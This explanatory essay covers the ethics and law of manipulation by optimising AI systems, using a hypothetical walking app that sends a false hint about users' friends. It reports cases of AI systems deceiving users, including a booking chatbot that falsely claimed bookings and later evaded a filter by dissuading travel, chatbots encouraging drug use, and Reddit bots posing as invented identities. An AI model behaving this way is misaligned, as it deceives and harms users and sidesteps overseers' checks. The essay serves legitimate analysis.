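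| Operating people | Yes | Seriously, because the app uses her affection for her friends as a lever |
| Mistakes | Yes | Slightly for the walk, which may do her good, and more for what she now believes about her friends |
| Other rights | Yes, if she has a right not to be deceived | As seriously as the same lie from a person she trusted |
| Domination | No, though it condemns the company's power if nobody can hold it to account | Mildly, since the company has 40,000 users who can easily delete the app |

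The hint's low success rate at getting people to walk isn't a good reason to consider it a minor wrong. It changes the recorded result for only 8 people in 100, and the new result is probably better for them. But the hint also lies to people about their friends being disappointed, and most of those who read it may well believe the lie, including many who stay on the sofa and are deceived just as much as the ones who go out.

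The presumption against the hint stands, because the users haven't forfeited their claim to honest treatment and aren't playing a game in which both sides expect to be fooled. They installed a health app, and people reasonably expect a health app to tell them the truth. The company therefore has a moral reason to send the honest goal reminder instead, even though the reminder gets three fewer people in every hundred to walk their 8,000 steps.

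## What does the law forbid, and is what it allows morally acceptable?

The moral presumption against the false hint doesn't settle whether the walking company may legally send it. The European Union and the United States forbid only particular kinds of manipulation, mostly those that cause serious harm or affect what people buy.

The EU's AI Act is the law that deals most directly with systems that steer people. The draft banned subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable groups, so it would not have applied to the hint. The version that became law in 2024 also covers deception, so the company can no longer defend itself by pointing out that users read every word of the message.

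### The EU ban, element by element

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act applies both to companies that sell AI systems and to companies that use them. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets it. A system breaks the ban only if all of the following are true:

1. It uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
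2. The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour.
3. It does so by appreciably weakening the person's ability to make an informed decision, and the person decides something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. There is a plausible causal link from the technique to the decision and from the decision to the harm.
5. The harm is significant, and it has either happened or is reasonably likely to happen.

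The first element is broad. Subliminal techniques include images that flash by too fast to notice, but the Commission also counts drawing someone's attention away from something. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or psychological weaknesses, and they don't have to be hidden, because the Act also covers influence that people notice but can't resist. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. One of the Commission's examples is a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to run a scam.

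For the third element, authorities normally consider an average member of the group the system targets, someone reasonably well informed and observant. That standard would not work for the chatbot that encouraged 2% of its simulated users to take drugs, because the other 98%, including the average user, got good advice. The Commission therefore allows authorities to look at particular individuals when a system tailors its influence to each person.

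Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. To decide whether it is significant, the Commission considers how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it can be undone, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort usually don't count as significant. Financial ruin would, and so would the harm from a companion app that made people so emotionally dependent that some became suicidal.

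Two of the Commission's examples are close to the walking app. In the first, a company offers a chatbot to help people live healthily, but it exploits some users' weaknesses and gets them to exercise without rest or water. If the company took no suitable precautions and a heart attack is a foreseeable result, the chatbot breaks the ban, even though nobody meant to cause harm. In the second, a chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission says this is outside the ban, because the discomfort of giving up is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it.

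The Commission's second verdict does not depend on whether the smokers agreed to subliminal treatment. On most accounts of what is wrong with manipulation, their agreement would matter a great deal. A smoker who had decided to carry on smoking could reasonably object to a program that changed her mind without her noticing, even if it helped her live much longer.

### Manipulation without intent

The Commission says that the ban covers systems that manipulate people even if no human intended it, although the word "purposefully" suggests that someone must intend the manipulation. This can happen, for instance, because the training data contained many examples of manipulation, the Commission says, citing Carroll and colleagues. It adds that a system can learn to deceive simply because deception improves its performance. Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot learned to deceive in this way,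 telling people it had booked flights when it hadn't.

There is an exception for incidental behaviour, provided the company has taken appropriate steps to prevent serious harm. A chatbot that occasionally gets a fact wrong isn't using a deceptive technique if its makers have warned users and built in safeguards. The Commission thus separates two questions that philosophers often treat as one. A system can manipulate people without anyone intending it, but whether the company has broken the law depends partly on how careful it was.

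This approach gives companies no reason to avoid looking at what their systems have learned, but the courts may reject it. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. The Commission says that authorities should read the bans narrowly because the fines are high, and a company's lawyers will argue that a narrow reading of "purposefully" requires a purpose.

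### Where persuasion ends

The ban doesn't apply to lawful persuasion. In the Commission's account, persuaders are open about their aims, give people relevant and accurate information, and help them to weigh it. Manipulation, in the same account, is mostly covert and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. For example, a shop is persuading customers if it analyses their emotions with their knowledge to give them better support, but manipulating them if it secretly infers their emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

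Consent can also move a practice across the line. The Commission thinks an app could use subliminal techniques to teach people a language if it was open about this and they freely agreed. ("Does a person's consent make it acceptable?" considers when such agreement is valid.)

Few advertisements or charity appeals meet the Commission's description of persuasion, because few explain their objectives and how they work to the people who see them. That alone doesn't make them illegal, since the ban has other conditions that must also be met. The AI Act's preamble says that common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are not harmful manipulation in themselves. Much influence is therefore neither persuasion in the Commission's sense nor forbidden by the Act.

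### Exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban also applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. But authorities don't have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, because the Act treats people in these groups as already less able to protect themselves.

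The Commission's examples include a toy that gives children digital rewards for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing on furniture, and an algorithm that targets people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory loans.

The list of vulnerabilities is short. The Commission says it excludes loneliness, because anyone can be lonely, and also gullibility. The omission of loneliness is notable because so many people use companion apps. Article 5(1)(a) can still cover a system that exploits lonely people, but only if an authority shows that the system used one of the forbidden techniques and impaired people's decisions.

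### The false hint under the AI Act

The false hint meets most of the conditions in Article 5(1)(a). It is deceptive, because it gives users false information about their friends. The company didn't intend this, but the system selected the hint for its effect on users' behaviour. That effect is unusually easy to demonstrate, because the company measured it in its own randomised test.

The company would not have a strong defence if it argued that the hint changed the result for only 8 people in 100 and so can't have distorted the average user's behaviour. The Commission borrows the idea of the average person from EU consumer law, where courts ask how a typical person would be likely to react and don't require proof that a certain percentage of people were affected.

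If the case against the company fails, it will be for lack of significant harm. An evening walk is good for most people. An hour of shame is a harm, but probably not one the Commission would call significant. The number of people affected is relevant, but the Commission says that the effect on individuals must be material and significant in each case, so sending the hint to 40,000 people is not enough.

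Showing the hint to an ordinary healthy adult probably doesn't break the ban, but showing it to a more vulnerable user could. A user with an eating disorder might already exercise compulsively, and one with depression might cut herself off from friends she believes are judging her. If the company could have foreseen such cases and did nothing, an authority might find that significant harm was reasonably likely.

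The Act gives a different answer from most of the moral accounts. The Commission says the bans protect autonomy and dignity and are meant to stop AI systems from reducing people to mere tools, which is close to Kant's objection. But a system can treat people this way without breaching the bans if it doesn't seriously harm them.

### Fines and enforcement

Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. If the walking company had a turnover of €2 million, its largest possible fine would be €140,000.

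The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but the powers to enforce them took effect in stages. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* dates enforcement by national authorities to 2 August 2025, when the Act's provisions on fines took effect. Its provisions on investigating AI systems took effect on 2 August 2026. From that date, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the European Commission could also investigate and enforce the rules on prohibited practices, alongside its new powers over the makers of general-purpose models. Anyone who thinks a system breaks the rules can complain to a national authority.

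No fine for manipulation under the AI Act has been widely reported as of early December 2026, four months after wider enforcement began. The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists nine bans. The newest, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Legislators left the two bans on manipulation unchanged when they added it.

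### Saying that a chatbot is an AI

Article 50 of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, also requires companies to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher for large companies.

This rule applies even if nobody is harmed and no decision is distorted. It would stop the walking company from having a chatbot pose as one of the user's friends. But it concerns only what the chatbot is, not what it is meant to achieve. A companion app can state on every screen that it is an AI and still show messages pleading with people not to log off. Several apps sent such messages in De Freitas and colleagues' tests.

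The Commission accepts that a notice may not be enough. It says that labelling a chatbot reduces the risk of deception, but that a labelled system could still fall under Article 5(1)(a) if it misled people and seriously harmed them. ("Does telling people make it acceptable?" examines how well such notices work.)

### EU consumer law

A practice that the AI Act permits may still break another law. The most important one for companies is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which bans businesses from using misleading or aggressive practices on consumers. An authority doesn't have to show significant harm, only that a practice is likely to make an average consumer take a *transactional decision*, such as buying or cancelling something, that they wouldn't otherwise have taken. Even accurate information can be misleading under the Directive if a company presents it in a way that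 distorts the decision.

Deciding to go for a walk isn't a transactional decision, but continuing to use a service is one under the Commission's guidance on the Directive. If the hint also brings people back to the app or makes them renew a subscription, the company may be breaking consumer law. That legal reason has little to do with why the hint seems wrong, since the user's main complaint is that the company lied about her friends.

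The EU's rules on *dark patterns*, designs that trick or push people into choices, have gaps. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans them only on online platforms, and only where neither the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive nor data protection law already applies. An app that only counts steps and sends messages is probably not an online platform.

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the Directive and close this gap. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would forbid any business to run an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The ban would cover the walking company and would apply even without serious harm.

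The proposal also lists designs that would always be illegal, and the Commission could add to the list without new legislation. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) mentions fake notifications among the practices that the law would ban. A notification about imaginary disappointed friends might count as one, depending on how the final text defines them. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists nagging pop-ups, so the walking company's hourly reminders could be banned too.

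Other parts of the proposal concern measures such as time spent, and would require companies to let people switch off features that encourage compulsive use. According to Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, this proposal and another on children's safety, the KIDS Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the draft's clarifications that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision and that personal circumstances, as well as age or disability, can make someone vulnerable.

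None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate the text, and it would not apply until 12 months after it entered into force. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover in cases the Commission handles itself.

### The United States

The United States has no federal ban on manipulation by AI systems. The closest law is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the Federal Trade Commission's long-standing tests, a practice is *deceptive* if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something likely to affect their choice or use of a product. A practice is *unfair* if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

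The deception test suits the false hint better than the unfairness test because it requires no proof of injury. The agency could argue that the hint changes how people use the app, though the company would answer that the hint isn't about the app itself. The unfairness test has the same problem as the AI Act, since one misleading reminder rarely causes substantial injury.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used its powers against manipulative design. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had signed people up for Prime without their clear consent and made it hard to cancel. The case rested partly on a separate law about online subscriptions, which matters because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act alone. That month, the FTC also ordered seven companies with companion chatbots to explain, among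 other things, how they make money from engagement.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, has a very narrow clause headed "Manipulation of Human Behavior". It forbids people to develop or deploy an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, harm to others or crime. The state's attorney general enforces the law and must first give companies 60 days to correct a violation. Penalties range from $10,000 for a violation that a company could have corrected to $200,000 for one that it couldn't.

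Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to encourage drug use because simulated users rewarded it. If a company trained such a chatbot by accident, the EU ban might apply, but the Texas clause probably wouldn't, because it includes the word "intentionally" and nobody intended the result. The clause suits cases where someone sets out to build a harmful system, which people who optimise a measure rarely do.

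California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, also took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies must tell users that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human, and they must have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them to take a break at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

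An early version of the California bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent companions from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. The law therefore deals with some of the worst consequences of optimising for engagement but still allows companies to optimise for it.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Does it forbid the false hint? |
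|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | In force, with wider enforcement since August | Probably not, because the harm is too small |
| AI Act, Article 50 | In force since August | No, unless a chatbot poses as a person |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force | Possibly, if the hint keeps people using or paying for the app |
| Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | Probably, if legislators keep the general ban |
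| Federal Trade Commission Act, Section 5 | In force | Possibly, as a deceptive practice |
| Texas AI law | Took effect in January | No |
| California companion chatbot law | Took effect in January | No, because the app isn't a companion chatbot |

### When the law forbids something harmless

The false hint shows that something can be wrong without clearly being illegal. The law can also forbid something that isn't clearly wrong. Suppose a call centre uses AI to detect boredom in its employees' voices, and offers the bored ones more interesting work. Even if they are delighted, the company has broken Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, which bans systems that infer emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons.

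One can defend the law even if this company did nothing else wrong. Employees often can't refuse monitoring by their employer, and most employers who track emotions may use the results less kindly than this one. An inspector would find it hard to tell the kind employers from the rest. A simple ban protects many people, though it also stops a few harmless projects.

The duty to disclose that a chatbot is an AI can work in the same way. If a restaurant's telephone system takes an order in a convincing human voice, the customer may get the right pizza and not care who took the order, but the restaurant has still left out the disclosure that the law requires.

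Consumer law also forbids some practices that happen to do good. A shop that falsely claims an offer ends tonight breaks the law even if the customer buys a kettle that she uses happily for ten years. She still has a moral complaint because the shop lied to her, just as the woman who went for a walk because of the false hint has one even if she enjoyed the walk.

A company usually has a moral reason to obey the law, even when breaking it would help people. A reasonable law that others obey gives the company some reason to obey it too, and a company with money at stake is a poor judge of whether its own case is an exception. But this reason can be outweighed. If a system that detected fear in a caller's voice could save a life, and the law forbade it, the moral case for breaking the law might be overwhelming.

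### A right not to be manipulated

Cass Sunstein, in *Manipulation as Theft* (2022), proposes that people have a right not to be manipulated, by governments as well as companies. He thinks this is clearly a moral right, and one that people can accept whether they care more about autonomy or welfare. He is more cautious about making it a legal right, because a general law against manipulation could be vague and far too broad.

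Sunstein's solution is to start with particular practices. His guiding idea is that some manipulators are thieves. A company that gets someone's money by hiding a fee where few people would look may not have lied, but it has taken the money without real agreement. The law already forbids theft by force and by fraud, and Sunstein thinks it should also forbid theft by manipulation.

The comparison with theft works well for hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. It also extends to time, since a company that uses its feed to trick someone into staying for an hour has taken something she can't get back. It works less well for the walking app. The company has lied to a woman who walks because of the hint, but it has taken only an evening she might have spent differently, and it may have improved her health. Sunstein's legal right would therefore leave out many cases that his moral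 right covers, as he intends.

### Reasons to keep the law narrow

The first reason is that "manipulation" is vague. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether guilt trips and nudges count, and a company can't obey a rule if nobody knows what it forbids. The vagueness matters more when a mistake can cost 7% of turnover. But this reason isn't decisive, because laws often use vague words that courts and regulators then make more precise. American law has banned "unfair" business practices since 1938, and "unfair" is hardly clearer than "manipulative".

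The Digital Fairness Act would combine the two approaches, with a general ban on manipulative interfaces and a list of specific banned designs. Companies could see from the list which designs to avoid, and the general ban would cover tricks that nobody has thought of yet. The general ban is particularly useful for learning systems, which can find a new trick as soon as the law rules out an old one. Similarly, the booking chatbot began talking people out of travelling once a filter had stopped it from lying about bookings. But companies can't know exactly what the general ban covers.

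A more practical difficulty is that manipulation is hard to prove. To show that someone manipulated a friend, a court might have to reconstruct what each of them was thinking, and few people would want judges to investigate ordinary quarrels that way. But this argument is weaker for companies that optimise a measure. The walking company's own records show what it sent, to whom, and how much difference it made. The company can't tell which 8 people in every 100 the hint affected, but a regulator can show that the hint worked without identifying them. The obstacle is getting access to the records, which is a reason to give regulators investigative powers rather than to permit manipulation.

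Free speech is the best of the three reasons. People exaggerate, flatter and play on each other's emotions all the time, and a government that could punish manipulation in general would have great power over politics, because officials could enforce the law mainly against their opponents' speeches. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the American Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and most of the justices agreed that the Constitution protects some false statements. A general ban on manipulation would be even harder to defend in an American court.

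The danger to free speech justifies leaving private conversations and political arguments largely unregulated, but not giving the same freedom to a company that tests falsehoods on its customers. American courts let governments forbid misleading advertising, and public debate seems to lose nothing if a walking app can't invent messages about people's friends.

### Is the EU ban too narrow?

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the draft ban because harm can build up gradually without any single event serious enough to count. For example, a feed might deprive someone of half an hour of sleep each night, but no single night's loss would seem serious.

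The final Act partly addresses this. Legislators added economic harm and harm to groups, and removed the requirement that the distortion be deliberate. The Commission says authorities should consider cumulative effects, and that psychological harm may build up before anyone notices it. But legislators also raised the threshold from harm to significant harm. An authority would still have to show that the lost sleep added up to significant harm, and that the feed used a forbidden technique rather than just being entertaining.

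Critics of the draft also wanted the law to treat lost time as a harm. Consumer policy is now moving in that direction. The Commission estimates that its proposed consumer rules could prevent €13.7 billion of losses to consumers a year, and Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) notes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that this figure includes the value of their time. If the proposal passes, the EU will have one law that applies to small losses only if they add up to serious harm, and another designed partly to prevent small losses. This division is reasonable, provided that the second law is strong enough.

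Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, thinks it leaves too much to users. For example, even with a right to switch off addictive features, someone who can't stop scrolling has to find the setting, decide to use it and not change her mind the next day. Companies can still turn the features on by default. A better rule might make companies leave them off until someone asks for them, although many people enjoy autoplay and would find this irritating.

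In *Digital Fairness Act*, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement. If they are right, banning one design at a time will be slow, because the measure that produced each design will still reward new ones. A general ban would help only if regulators check what systems have learned instead of waiting for complaints, since users may never notice the manipulation.

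A narrow ban on harm to individuals also does not easily cover Benn and Lazar's election example, in which a message with a 1% chance of changing each voter's mind reverses the result. No voter suffers significant harm, and the Commission mentions harm to society mainly as something that can accompany harm to individuals. A separate EU law on political advertising requires explicit consent before a campaign uses people's personal data to target them online, and forbids profiling based on sensitive data such as religion or health. But a campaign that met those conditions could still send its most misleading message to the voters most likely to believe it.

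## Does a person's consent make it acceptable?

*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* states that competent adults can, by consenting, permit acts that would otherwise violate their rights. For example, cutting someone open is normally a crime, but a surgeon may do it with the patient's agreement. So if the walking app's users have a right to honest treatment, perhaps they can waive it.

Companies that steer people's behaviour can usually point to an agreement that their users accepted by pressing a button when they signed up. Whether pressing the button permits anything depends on what consent requires.

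### What valid consent requires

The most detailed answers come from medicine. Doctors once expected patients to trust their decisions, but over the 20th century the profession moved towards putting patients in charge of their own care, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. For research, the Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, states that "the voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential".

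Bioethicists often divide informed consent into five elements, which the encyclopedia article *Informed Consent* lists as disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent. Here is roughly what each means for a knee operation.

1. The surgeon tells the patient what the operation involves, what could go wrong and what else she could do.
2. The patient understands this.
3. Nobody else controls her decision.
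4. She is capable of deciding, which she might not be if she were delirious.
5. She authorises the operation.

She can also change her mind at any time before the anaesthetic takes effect.

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, distinguish two senses of informed consent. In *autonomous authorisation*, someone who understands a proposal intentionally permits it, without being controlled by others. *Effective consent* is whatever satisfies the rules of a hospital or a court. A patient who signs a form she hasn't understood may give effective consent without autonomously authorising anything. According to *Informed Consent*, American polls found that most doctors took the term to mean a signed form or the act of informing the patient. Clicking "I agree" can similarly meet a legal requirement without settling whether the manipulation is morally acceptable.

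The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most medical ethicists think manipulation makes consent invalid. Based on the five elements, the reason may be that trickery gives a patient a false idea of what she is agreeing to, and pressure makes her agreement less voluntary.

Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue instead that researchers have to disclose information mainly to avoid gaining illegitimate control over someone's decision, which would be a form of fraud. So consent can be valid even if the person doesn't understand everything she should have been told. This matters for apps because hardly anyone reads the terms. On their view, a user can validly consent without reading every clause, but a company that hides an important clause so that she will miss it is controlling her decision.

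People can still consent to being manipulated. Someone who freely agrees to play a card game, for example, accepts that other players may bluff. But if she was manipulated into agreeing, her agreement is void.

### When the system designs the consent screen

Suppose the walking company asks users for permission to send them manipulative messages. It already has a system that finds the most effective wording, so it uses that system for the consent screen too. The measure is the share of users who press "Agree". The results of this invented test are as follows.

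| Consent screen | Share who agree |
|---|---|
| "May we try to make you feel guilty if you don't walk?", with equal buttons for yes and no | 20% |
| "Help me reach my goals!", with a large green button and a small grey "Not now" | 70% |
| The same screen, shown just after a good walk, with a line saying that most of the user's friends have agreed | 85% |

The system picks the last one, whether or not the line about friends is true. The company now has permission from 85% of its users, but it got that permission with the kind of influence the permission was supposed to excuse. Asking users for permission to optimise the consent screen wouldn't help, because the company would need another screen to ask for that permission.

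The design of a consent screen affects how many people agree. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the opt-out button from the first page of a cookie notice raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. That design was the same for everyone, but in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the legal scholar Tegan Cohen describes how machine learning could adapt an interface to each person's biases and lapses of attention. Applied to consent, this would mean finding the screen on which each person is least likely to refuse.

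The company could say that it has to show people some screen, and any layout will influence them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a man on a packed underground train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival out of the door so that the rival misses a job interview.

The practical way to avoid this circular reasoning is to keep the AI system from optimising the consent screen. Someone can write the screen in plain words, make both buttons the same size and then leave it unchanged. If the company wants to test the screen, it should measure how many users can say a week later what they agreed to.

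### Facebook and the news feed

Cass Sunstein recounts in *Manipulation* that Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week in 2012, showing some people fewer posts with positive words and others fewer with negative words. People who saw fewer positive posts went on to write fewer of their own, and the same was true of negative posts.

Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014, in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*. The effect was tiny. When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words in what people wrote fell by about 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand.

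Nobody had asked the users whether they wanted to take part, but the paper argued that they had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its ethics board didn't need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment itself. The US government's rules on human research didn't apply to Facebook because it was a private company. The journal's editor later published an expression of concern that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

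Judged by the five elements, the editor's concern was too mild. A user who accepts a general data policy learns nothing about an experiment on her mood, and she can't opt out of something she doesn't know is happening. Kramer replied that the team had wanted to find out whether friends' happy posts made people miserable, and that the effect was barely detectable. He apologised for the anxiety the paper had caused. Facebook also admitted that it had gone about the study the wrong way, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

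The legal scholar Michelle Meyer gave a better defence by arguing that Facebook's ordinary algorithm was already choosing what people saw, with unknown effects on their moods. It seems odd to object to a company comparing two feeds if nobody would have objected to it switching everyone to either one. This shows that the experiment was hardly worse than Facebook's ordinary practice. But it could equally show that the ordinary practice needs better permission than agreement to a data policy.

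### The bots on Change My View

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a mark called a *delta* to anyone who changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in these debates. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that their accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, or about eight for every 100 comments.

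Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) report in *How Far Did They Go?* that the system generated sixteen possible replies to each post, and a language model compared them to choose which one to publish. The system tailored some replies to the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their old posts. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the 1,532 comments later released claimed some identity in the first person. The forum's moderators said the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

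The researchers even claimed consent that no user had given. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes their instructions to the model that profiled users, in which they said that the users had "provided informed consent" and that the model need not worry about ethics.

It is unclear whether anyone approved the study. A university ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice wasn't binding. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher left in September and started the experiment only afterwards.

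Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said it broke the site's user agreement. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned that the profiling might have been illegal, but she had not opened a formal investigation when the story broke. The lead researcher received a formal warning.

The researchers told critics that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). They later apologised and decided not to publish.

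Their strongest point is that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them. But researchers can ask for a more general permission. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people who knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. For eight weeks, some of them used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. It moved their opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues grant that people who expect persuasion may be harder to persuade, so a general warning may distort the results. That drawback seems acceptable, since the alternative is to experiment on people who have agreed to nothing.

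The Zurich researchers could also have asked the moderators, who told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first. The moderators might well have refused, but that wouldn't have been a reason not to ask.

Individual consent would not have answered every objection. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were debating with humans, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. A loss of trust would affect everyone who uses the forum, including people who never spoke to a bot. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that future guidelines may need to include consulting the community, because rules designed to protect individuals can fail to address harm to a group.

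### Agreeing to a goal without knowing the means

Even a company that honestly asks users to consent to an optimising system can tell them only what it is trying to achieve, because it can't describe methods that the system hasn't found yet.

People often agree to a goal and leave the means to someone else. A patient doesn't approve each stitch, and a runner doesn't approve each instruction from a coach. This works because both sides have a similar idea of what surgeons and coaches do. If a coach rang a runner's mother and pretended that the runner had collapsed, the runner's stated wish to get faster wouldn't excuse it.

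An optimising system has no such shared idea to limit it, and the more options it tries, the likelier it is to find something that users never had in mind. Suppose that one candidate message in 100 is a trick that beats every honest message. If the walking company tests *n* messages, the chance that at least one of them is such a trick is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

That figure is about 10% with 10 messages and over 99% with 500. A company that promised "helpful reminders" when it had 10 messages may have been sincere, but the promise will probably turn out to be false once a language model is writing hundreds.

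Tegan Cohen similarly argues that privacy notices protect people poorly, because people who hand over their data can't foresee how a company will later use it to influence them. Refusing to share data may not help much either, since a system can learn from other people who resemble them.

Companies can make consent more meaningful by limiting the methods a system may use instead of trying to predict them. If a company promises to send only true statements, at most twice a day, users know what they are agreeing to, however many messages the system tries. The Fitbit trial set such a limit by using a fixed list of messages. If the company later wants to go beyond its limits, it can ask for consent again.

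### Three walkers

Three people use the walking app. Anna accepted terms that mention "personalised messages to improve your experience". Ravi told the app that he wants to walk more and would like help. Clare has tried pleasant reminders for years and asked the app to trick or shame her into walking.

| Message | Has Anna consented? | Has Ravi consented? | Has Clare consented? |
|---|---|---|---|
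| A reminder of the user's own goal | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| "You walked less than 90% of users", when true | Doubtful | Probably | Yes |
| Nagging every hour | No | Only if he chose it | Yes, within limits |
| The false hint about friends | No | No | Perhaps |

Anna's agreement permits very little. It may give the company a legal basis for processing some of her data, but nobody would take it as permission to lie to her.

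Ravi has given the company a reason to steer him. Tegan Cohen discusses an app that uses peer pressure and emotional appeals to help people stop smoking, and counts this as persuasion because the user knows what the app is doing and shares its aim. That seems right when the app makes Ravi feel bad with a true comparison. It doesn't extend to the false hint, because Ravi knows that the app is meant to get him to walk but doesn't know that it makes things up. Most people who ask for help probably assume that it will be honest.

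Clare's case is the only one in which the false hint might be acceptable, but her request is partly self-defeating. If she remembers making it, she won't believe that her friends are disappointed. If the app mixes true and false messages so that she can't tell them apart, she may start to doubt messages her friends really sent.

Clare can waive her own claim not to be deceived, but she can't give the company permission to make up her friends' feelings. If she is cold to a friend at dinner because of an invented reproach, the friend can fairly complain even though Clare consented. The company would do better to shame her with something true, or to invent a sarcastic cartoon trainer.

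### Asking to be bound, fooled or treated

Clare is trying to bind her future self. In the classic example, Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him. In psychiatry, a *Ulysses contract* is an instruction that someone with a recurring illness writes while well, asking doctors to treat her during the next episode even if she refuses.

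People sometimes choose to risk their own money to commit themselves to a goal. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) tested a savings account in the Philippines whose holders lost their money if they failed a test for smoking after six months. About 11% of the smokers who were offered the account accepted it, and being offered it made smokers three percentage points more likely to pass the test. But most turned the offer down, so even if some of a company's users want to be bound, the company can't assume that the others do.

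Ulysses had advantages over a user of the walking app. He knew exactly what the ropes would do, his crew would untie him once the ship was out of earshot, and they gained nothing by keeping him tied up. Clare's permission would be more like his if she chose the tactics from a list, set a date for them to stop and used an app whose owner didn't profit from her attention.

In games and shows, people can consent to being tricked without knowing how. A person watching a magician doesn't know where the coin will go, and would enjoy the show less if she did, but she knows what kind of thing will happen and roughly where it will end. If the magician keeps her watch, she can object that she agreed to be fooled only about the trick. Similarly, players who accept bluffing as part of a mobile game can object if the game uses false countdowns to sell them extra lives.

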